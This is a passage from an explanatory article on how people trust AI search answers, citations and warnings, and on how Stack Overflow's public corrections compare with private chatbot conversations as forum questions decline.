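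| Compared with the plain AI answer | Change in trust | p |
|---|---|---|
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | 0.27 |
| With links | +0.091 | 0.03 |
| With doubtful claims highlighted | −0.157 | below 0.01 |
| With a figure for how many users found it helpful | +0.018 | 0.64 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | 0.77 |

To calculate the p-values, the researchers used a computer to reshuffle people among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one. The first result looked significant in their main analysis, but that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence. The paper's headline finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is therefore weak. People were also somewhat less willing to share the AI version with a friend, and that result was still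 significant in the reshuffling test.

The "AI" label clearly lowered trust on only one of nine topics, government policy to fight inflation. The answer on that topic was partly wrong, because it recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. One result out of nine could easily be chance, though suspicion of AI may have made people read more carefully.

Showing a percentage of "users who found this helpful" had no effect on average because half of the percentages were high (65% to 95%) and half were low (5% to 35%). The researchers picked them at random, so they had nothing to do with the quality of the answers. Trust was still 0.21 points lower with the low percentages than with the high ones, a larger difference than links made.

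### Warnings on everything and warnings on one claim

ChatGPT has long displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Two experiments tested similar warnings, and neither found a clear effect on trust.

In Greussing and colleagues' first sunscreen experiment, run in October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a conversation with the chatbot ChatAI. Half of them first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. This group did not rate the chatbot as significantly less trustworthy (p = 0.11) or its information as significantly less credible (p = 0.15). They rated it as slightly less objective, but the difference was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted all three ratings much better than the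 disclaimer did.

Many participants may have ignored the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told. But the result was the same among those who passed. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer's wording was too general and that a warning about a particular claim might work better.

*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) describes a survey experiment, published by the Norwegian School of Economics, that compared trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia. Some participants were reminded of the warning about incorrect information on ChatGPT's website, but the reminder had no measurable effect. Participants considered Google more functional and reliable than ChatGPT and just as helpful, and they considered ChatGPT more helpful than Wikipedia. The article gives no sample size, so it is unclear how small an effect the survey could have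 detected.

Everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct, so a disclaimer that reduced trust more would have moved people towards relying on it too little. A general warning could still be useful if it made people test a risky command before running it, but neither experiment measured whether people checked the answers.

Highlighting is more specific because it marks individual statements. In Li and Aral's experiment, green marked statements that web pages supported, and orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If about half the answers had each version, this difference accounts for nearly all of the average fall of 0.157, and trust in answers with both colours barely fell. The paper describes a fall in both versions, which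 is hard to reconcile with those averages.

Participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they responded usefully, by doubting the orange sentences and believing the green ones. Colours did lead more people to the right choice in the vehicle-shopping experiment, where the researchers had made sure the colours marked the mistakes.

### Links that nobody has opened

Almost all developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey wanted AI tools to cite their sources. In Li and Aral's experiment, links increased trust in answers only slightly, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was larger among people who did not work in technology, so the average may overstate the effect on programmers.

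On some pages, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants trusted those answers only 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most probably never opened the bad link, since those shown links made about one extra click for every three pages, and fewer as the survey went on.

The researchers changed a single link and left the text alone, so an answer with a broken link was as accurate as before, and people were not wrong to rate it the same. The experiment shows that people gave credit for links they hadn't checked, but not that links made them worse at spotting false claims.

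The inflation answer is a better example of misplaced trust. It linked to an article about how governments fight deflation, which was a clue that something was wrong. Yet inflation was one of the three topics on which links clearly increased trust.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to web pages that matched the answer, while others got random pages from other participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and people saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over a number.

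Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The small difference between one and five was not statistically reliable.

Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their estimates only weakly support this. Relevant citations raised trust ratings by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random ones scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Judging by how widely the ratings varied, the margin of error on that gain is roughly 0.2 either way, so the gain may be zero.

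Most people who saw random citations couldn't have noticed that they were irrelevant. Random and relevant citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, which people did for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Even if each of those checks had lowered a rating by a full point, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1. Different people saw the two kinds of citations, so part of the gap in ratings between random and relevant citations may reflect who was in each group and what they asked.

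People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Some probably checked because they already had doubts, and others may have become doubtful after seeing an irrelevant web address. The effect did not seem to last, since people who uncovered a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

### How often does the page support the claim?

Whether credit for unopened links is deserved depends on what the pages contain. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured this in two ways:

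citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Human judges checked answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, 51.5% of sentences were supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). An answer with ten sentences and only one citation, which is accurate, would score 10% on recall and 100% on precision. The engines whose answers seemed most helpful also had the least accurate citations. The comparison covers only four engines, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that some engines copied text closely from web pages, making their citations accurate but their answers less relevant to the question.

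Those figures are out of date. In the newest large audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for trending searches in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and the text that the researchers' software could retrieve did not mention another 7.0%.

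A reader who assumes that the cited page contains the claim will be wrong about one time in nine. This isn't the rate at which claims are false, because a true claim can be cited to the wrong page, and a page that does contain the claim can itself be wrong.

Many readers glance at the name of the website instead of opening the page. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the other results on Google's first page, but that the quality of a site had little to do with whether its page supported the claim. A well-known name is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence beside it.

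Results were much worse for longer reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with citations. Among the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them, depending on the model.

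When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and were relevant, so a reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject learns little about whether the claim is correct.

The percentages depend heavily on the scoring. In this audit, a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Another LLM judged most of the claims, after the researchers compared 50 to 100 of its judgements with their own. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with much better results, from 78% accurate citations for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. None of the audits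 focused on programming questions.

A page can also support a claim without being an independent source. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), four popular AI search engines cited some AI-generated pages.

### When accurate sources are one click away

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links on both right and wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An LLM called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

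| Agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

The last row shows discernment measured from people's behaviour instead of their ratings. Discernment starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

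Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Most other cues and phrasings that researchers have tried reduce one and increase the other.

Links helped less when Theta also gave an explanation, as chatbots nearly always do. Adding links to an explanation increased agreement with right answers by less than 2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 6 points. People were also slightly less likely to open a link when they had an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

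Links did not bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. When Theta was wrong and gave links but no explanation, participants chose the right answer 32% of the time, yet their average confidence was 5.43 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.50 when Theta was right. Participants were less confident in both cases when Theta gave neither links nor an explanation.

Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. They still gave the wrong answer more often than not, perhaps because they skimmed the page or opened one of the three that didn't settle the question.

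This is close to a best case for links, because Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant and mostly contained accurate information. That was true even of sources attached to wrong answers, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of catching the error. The researchers warn that broken or worthless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. An experiment that varied the accuracy of both the answer and the cited pages would show how quickly the benefit disappears as citations get worse.

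### Clues in the answer itself

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes", but the populations it gave, 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, make Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation.

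A contradiction is a good cue by the odds formula, because none of the twelve right explanations contained one. But seven in ten people still accepted the answer when its explanation contained a contradiction, although they could have noticed it by doing one division. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which came from only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would be more specific than a general warning.

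Programmers can use both kinds of cue more easily than most readers. They can often look up a function name on an official page, and running the code can show that it doesn't do what the explanation says.

But a citation can support only what an answer includes. A chatbot that produces the insecure XML code could link to Oracle's reference page for the Java class that adds the indentation, and every method name in the answer would match the page. An auditor would count the citation as accurate, but the warning about external entities is in the security guide, which the answer would need to cite only if it mentioned the risk.

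## What do forum corrections do, and what is lost without them?

A Stack Overflow reader warned about the insecure XML code only after about ten years, but everyone who opened the page afterwards could see the warning. A community correction is a public comment, edit, vote or rival answer that exposes or repairs an error in a forum post. A chatbot conversation can't receive one because only one person is reading it.

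Community corrections tend to catch errors that many readers run into and miss errors that few people can recognise. Even after a reader reports an error, the faulty answer often stays unchanged. Chatbots have other ways to remove errors, and some are faster, but a user who finds a mistake has no way to warn the next person who asks. Stack Overflow now gets about 1% as many new questions as it did when ChatGPT appeared.

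### How an error gets reported

Someone posts an answer, and readers try it. If it fails, a reader can vote it down, post a rival answer, suggest an edit or leave a comment. Comments let people point out a mistake or an outdated function without changing the post (*RAG-Reflect*, 2026). The edit history records who made each change and when.

All this can happen quickly. *The Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* (2018) describes a question that received two answers, seven comments and an edit in less than 40 minutes.

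But most readers rarely or never report errors. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month, but 68% rarely or never took part in it. Some readers can't comment at all, because commenting requires at least 50 reputation points unless the user wrote the question or the answer (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*). A newcomer who discovers a security hole in an old answer has to earn those points before pointing it out in a comment.

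### Many readers and few readers

A simple model shows why the number of readers matters. Suppose each reader has the same probability *d* of finding an error and reporting it, and that readers act independently. The chance that *n* readers all fail to report it is:

P(unreported) = (1 − d)^n

The probability *d* is the chance that a reader notices the error multiplied by the chance that a reader who notices it reports it. If one reader in 20 notices the error, and one in 50 of those reports it, *d* is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000. On a page with 5,000 readers, the chance that nobody reports the error is then 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. On a page with 50 readers, it is 0.999^50, or about 95%.

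The model also gives the average number of people who read the answer before any warning appears, counting the person who finally reports the error:

readers without a warning = (1 − (1 − d)^n) ÷ d

Of the 5,000 people who read the popular page, about 993 do so before the warning appears, and roughly 4,000 see the warning. Of the 50 who read the other page, 49 do so before the warning appears, so hardly anyone benefits. Corrections on a popular page therefore protect later readers but not early ones.

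### When everyone misses the same thing

Real readers are not independent, and some errors are harder to find than others. A missing bracket stops the program for everyone who tries it. The XML flaw causes no visible failure in ordinary use, so thousands of people can use the code and be satisfied with it.

Suppose half of all errors have a *d* of one in 500 and the other half are invisible to every visitor. The average *d* is still one in 1,000, but the results are very different.

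| Readers | Chance of no report, all errors alike | Chance of no report, half of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 61% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 50% |

It makes almost no difference on a page with few readers, but on a popular page it raises the chance of an unreported error from less than 1% to 50%, and another million readers wouldn't lower that chance. A programmer who assumes that one of thousands of users would have reported a problem is right about the missing bracket but wrong about the XML code.

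Readers also influence each other. Someone who half suspects a problem may see a score of 355 and decide the mistake must be their own, or assume that somebody else will report it. If 5,000 readers behave like 50 groups in which everyone makes the same judgement, the chance of no report goes back up to 95%. A comment about one flaw may also prompt others to look for more, but this helps only after somebody has made the first report.

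### What the comments say

Zhang and colleagues studied 22.7 million Stack Overflow answers, using data from September 2017, and found that about half had at least one comment. They read 768 comments and classed about three-quarters as informative, meaning that the comment added something besides praise or irrelevant chat. This category includes questions and remarks about an answer's advantages, so the share that corrected an error was smaller. All 768 comments came from answers with more than five comments, which tend to be popular.

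A typical correction appeared under a recommendation for node-inspector, a debugging tool. The commenter said the tool no longer worked with the latest versions of Node.js and suggested a replacement.

Many readers would not have seen such a comment if it had arrived late. Stack Overflow showed five comments under each answer and hid the rest, 4.4 million in total, behind a link. It was supposed to show the comments with the most up-votes, but 87.7% of comments had no votes, and ties went to the older comment. In 79% of the answers with hidden comments, the order was oldest first. The hidden comments were informative about as often as the visible ones (72.9% compared with 75.3%), and Zhang and colleagues report that Google did not index them. One hidden comment warned that an Android function in the answer was out of date, which none of the visible comments mentioned.

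Only 5.8% of answers had hidden comments, but the pages with those answers drew about 30% of all views. The formula predicts that errors on such pages are the most likely to be reported, but late reports were hardest to see there.

Votes are also a poor guide to whether a comment is right. Users can vote a comment up but not down, so a mistaken objection and a correct one that nobody noticed both have a score of zero. A reader who can't judge the objection can't tell from the score which kind it is.

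Votes on answers have a different weakness, because votes cast before anyone knows about a flaw still count after it is found. This may be one reason the insecure answers in the sample by Chen and colleagues had a higher average score than the secure ones.

### From a comment to a repair

A comment can warn readers, but the answer's code stays the same until someone edits it. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites earlier research in which people edited only 4.6% of answers after any comment. That figure makes the site look worse than it is, since a comment that says "thanks" or asks a side question doesn't need an edit.

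Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied comments that called for a response in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*. They found 52,177 threads in which a comment used a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated", then examined 669 answers that really were obsolete. Users updated 20.5% of these answers and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases. When users reacted, they took 118 days on average.

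These figures probably understate the amount of repair. The researchers excluded any thread in which the question or an answer contained the same keyword as the comment, to avoid discussions that were already about obsolete software. But someone who repairs an obsolete answer often adds a line such as "the old method is now deprecated", which would have excluded the thread.

Readers could also get the right information without an edit, because nearly 45% of the comments supplied an updated solution. And about 64% of the obsolete answers remained valid for people with older versions of the software.

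In the full set, 58.4% of obsolete answers got their warning within 24 hours of posting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these answers were probably out of date when written. *SOTorrent* (2018), a study of how posts change, found a similar pattern in edits, with 78.2% made on the day of posting and 87.4% made by the post's own author. Someone who has just posted an answer is still there to correct it, but ten years later they may have changed jobs or stopped using the language.

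Late corrections depend heavily on people who had never taken part in the thread. They pointed out 38.2% of the obsolete answers, compared with 24.3% for the people who wrote the answers and 20.5% for those who asked the questions. In a private conversation, there are no outsiders to point out an obsolete answer.

At least one reader had reported each answer in that sample as obsolete, so the sample can't show how many obsolete answers nobody reported. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this by studying answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Anyone can look up whether an RFC has been replaced. Of 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced RFC, users had updated only 611 (5.7%) to refer to the new one. Many of those mentions were probably harmless, since a new version of a protocol often keeps most of the old one.

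Some code on forums goes out of date because the project it was copied from changes. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, traced 153 pieces of Java code in accepted answers back to their open-source projects. In 100 cases the project had since changed its version, although only 10 of the copies contained a bug. One copy, posted in 2009 to convert file sizes into a readable form, matched code in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. Hadoop's developers rewrote the original in 2013 to remove a race condition, a fault that appears only when parts of a program run at the same time. Someone who tried the copy once would almost certainly have seen it work. In October 2017 it was still unchanged on Stack Overflow, and the page had 2,886 views.

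Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed 201 answerers with high reputations. Of the 131 who had been notified of outdated code in their answers, 26 said they rarely or never fixed it. The other 80% claimed to fix it at least sometimes, a much better record than one repair in five. Both figures can be right, because people with high reputations look after their answers more than most, but some may also remember the times they fixed code better than the times they didn't.

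Even a perfect correction reaches only people who read the page after it is made. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow Answer Edits* (2025) cites research showing that 43 popular open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had missed security fixes already on Stack Overflow, because their developers had copied code and lost track of where it came from.

### Trusting a page because others can fix it

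Some readers value the possibility of correction even when they see no correction on the page. In a Penn State Q&A, S. Shyam Sundar and Yongnam Jung discuss focus groups they held about ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia. Participants said they trusted Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, so someone will correct a mistake. They liked Google for its range of results. Humanlike conversation raised their trust in ChatGPT, but they were also sceptical of its answers because it gave no references.

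The study was small, and most participants worked or studied in higher education, where people had heard a lot about chatbots' mistakes. What people say in a focus group may also differ from what they do. Still, the two reasons for trust are not equally good. The chance that an error gets fixed depends on how many people read and can change a page, so it makes more sense to trust a busy Wikipedia article for that reason than one that 50 people have read. A user can't tell from a good conversation whether anyone else has tested the answer.

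The Stack Overflow studies counted comments and edits but did not measure whether people who see a correction stop believing the answer. Stack Overflow says that reading comments is the top-ranked activity on its site, so many people at least see them.

Related experiments give mixed evidence on whether corrections change readers' minds. Specific facts weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and most comments about obsolete answers included some evidence, such as a version number or a link, which should make them more convincing than a bare "this is wrong". But most people accepted an LLM's wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted it, so a clue on the page is not always enough. The experiment in which a forum format raised belief in false claims did not compare threads with and without a correction.

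A direct test would show programmers the same faulty answer with and without a correction below it. It would also need to include correct answers with mistaken objections, because readers who believe every objection would reject both the insecure XML code and the repaired version.

### A correction that one person sees

Suppose instead that 5,000 people ask a chatbot the question and all get the same wrong answer. If *d* is still one in 1,000, about five of them notice the error and tell the chatbot, which then writes a better answer for those five. The other 4,995 get no warning, whereas about 4,000 people would have seen one on the forum.

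Forums and AI agents differ in who can see a correction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the example of a team in which one person used to solve an odd problem and record the solution in a shared document, often with a link to the Stack Overflow thread. Now each member asks an AI agent separately, and five people get five slightly different answers to the same question. Cornelißen also notes that a thread had a date and comments showing whether the solution still worked, while an agent's answer has neither.

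Variation between answers can make errors easier to find, but only if people compare them. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. If two people ask the same question, one will get a right answer and the other a wrong one 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which gives them a reason to investigate if they compare answers. Both answers will be wrong 9% of the time. But if the chatbot learned the same mistake from hundreds of web pages, it may repeat it on every attempt, so asking again would not expose the mistake.

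### Other ways to correct a chatbot

Several ways of catching errors don't require other readers. By running its own tests, a coding agent removes many of the errors that forum readers are good at finding. Tests help less with the XML flaw unless the agent checks for it specifically, but an LLM trained on thousands of security warnings is more likely to do so than a programmer who has never heard of the attack. A chatbot with web search can also find the warning in a thread and pass it on, even if most visitors wouldn't scroll down to it.

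Developers can also correct errors by retraining a model or changing its instructions. The fix reaches everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a correction in one forum thread leaves the same bad code in dozens of others. But the developer has to learn about the error first. Users can report it if the product has a feedback button, though other users normally can't see the report, and nobody outside the company can check whether it led to a change.

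Stack Overflow has started to build a shared record for AI systems. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply to predictions of its demise, which describes a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents can share what they have learned and verify one another's solutions. If it works, agents could see the errors that others find, and they might report a far larger share of the errors they find than people do. But they may also be less independent than human readers, because a thousand copies of one model that all overlook the same flaw count as a single reader in the formula.

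Forums are a flawed standard of comparison. The average wait for a response to an obsolete answer is 118 days, which is too long for someone with a broken server. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. A beginner who expects that treatment may never post a question that would have prompted a correction. Accepted answers can also be wrong, as the insecure ones in the sample by Chen and colleagues show.

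The two systems also depend on each other. Much of LLMs' programming knowledge comes from forum threads, including the objections. If people stop posting corrections in public, future models will have to learn about new errors from manuals, code and their own tests. Cornelißen points out that it is an open question whether those can fully replace the threads.

### Fewer questions

Researchers noticed a fall in posting within months of ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), an early version of a paper they published in 2024, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions it answered badly at the time. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

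effect = change on Stack Overflow − change on the comparison sites

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the sites, such as holidays. This leaves a 16% fall in weekly posts, which was larger for programming languages on which ChatGPT had more training data.

According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found that questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared, but found no effect on Reddit. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that answers fell too, with 22% fewer in a period after the release than in one before it, a larger drop than for questions or comments.

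Those early figures now look small. Cornelißen's counts come from Stack Exchange's public database in late October 2026.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly figures change depending on when someone runs the query. PPC Land counted 1,442 questions for July 2026 when it ran the query in August, and Cornelißen counted 1,175 for the same month in October. Deleted questions disappear from the database, which would explain that drop, but not why the count for June rose from 1,076 to 1,705. Small changes from month to month therefore mean little, but these discrepancies are far too small to explain a 99% fall since November 2022.

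### AI and the other suspects

Stack Overflow's decline began long before chatbots. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and many former users blame strict moderation and a harsh tone towards beginners. In 2023, the site's volunteer moderators went on strike over its policy on AI-generated content. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) also describes users vandalising content in protest against the company's AI plans. Poleg concludes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that AI alone can't explain the fall after 2022.

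The speed of the decline nevertheless suggests that AI is the main cause. The number of questions fell by an average of about 0.6% a month between March 2014 and November 2022, then by about 7% a month over the next two years. If the earlier rate had continued, Stack Overflow would have had about 82,000 new questions in September 2026, instead of 969. Meanwhile, the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

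The strike explains little of the 16% effect, because the 2023 study appeared while the strike was still going on, so most of its data must predate it. The Reddit result is harder to interpret. Reddit's users had ChatGPT too, so ChatGPT didn't draw users away from every forum. Perhaps people go to Reddit for company and discussion as well as for answers, or perhaps Stack Overflow's reputation for rudeness made its users more willing to leave, in which case both ChatGPT and that reputation contributed to the effect.

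The fall may also reinforce itself. When fewer people answer, new questions wait longer for a reply, which gives people another reason to ask a chatbot. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 99% fall AI caused.

### Which questions and which people

Easy questions were the first to decline on forums. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted between 2020 and 2025, most of them about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. They found no similar shift in topics from 2019 to 2022, which supports AI as the cause.

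Forums lost most of their difficult questions, but they lost easy ones faster. Han and colleagues describe difficult questions as becoming more common, which is true only of their share. If the percentages hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,000 in December 2025.

Some types of unusual questions did increase for a while. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li on the months after ChatGPT's release. Posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while posts that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. That increase can't have lasted, because it is larger than the total number of questions in September 2026.

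The loss of easy questions matters less for corrections than one might expect from the numbers, because the archive already answers many of them. Readers can still comment on old threads, and a count of new questions doesn't measure how many people visit. But a library released in 2026 has no archive, so a flaw in the usual way of using it may never appear in a thread where a stranger could point it out.

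Studies differ on who is leaving forums. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven communities on the wider Stack Exchange network. The committed regulars barely changed, but on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half.

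The two studies covered different sites, so both may be right. Either kind of loss would weaken the correction mechanism. Experts have a higher *d* for errors that most readers can't see, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who wrote informative comments had somewhat higher reputations than people who wrote uninformative ones. Newcomers have a low *d* at first, but some of them become the experts who notice a flaw ten years later.

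Some of this work may have moved. Programmers also report errors in the discussion pages of open-source projects, where the code's maintainers can see them. Cornelißen advises developers to ask questions there so that both people and LLMs can learn from the replies. A falling count on one site doesn't measure how much public correction remains elsewhere.
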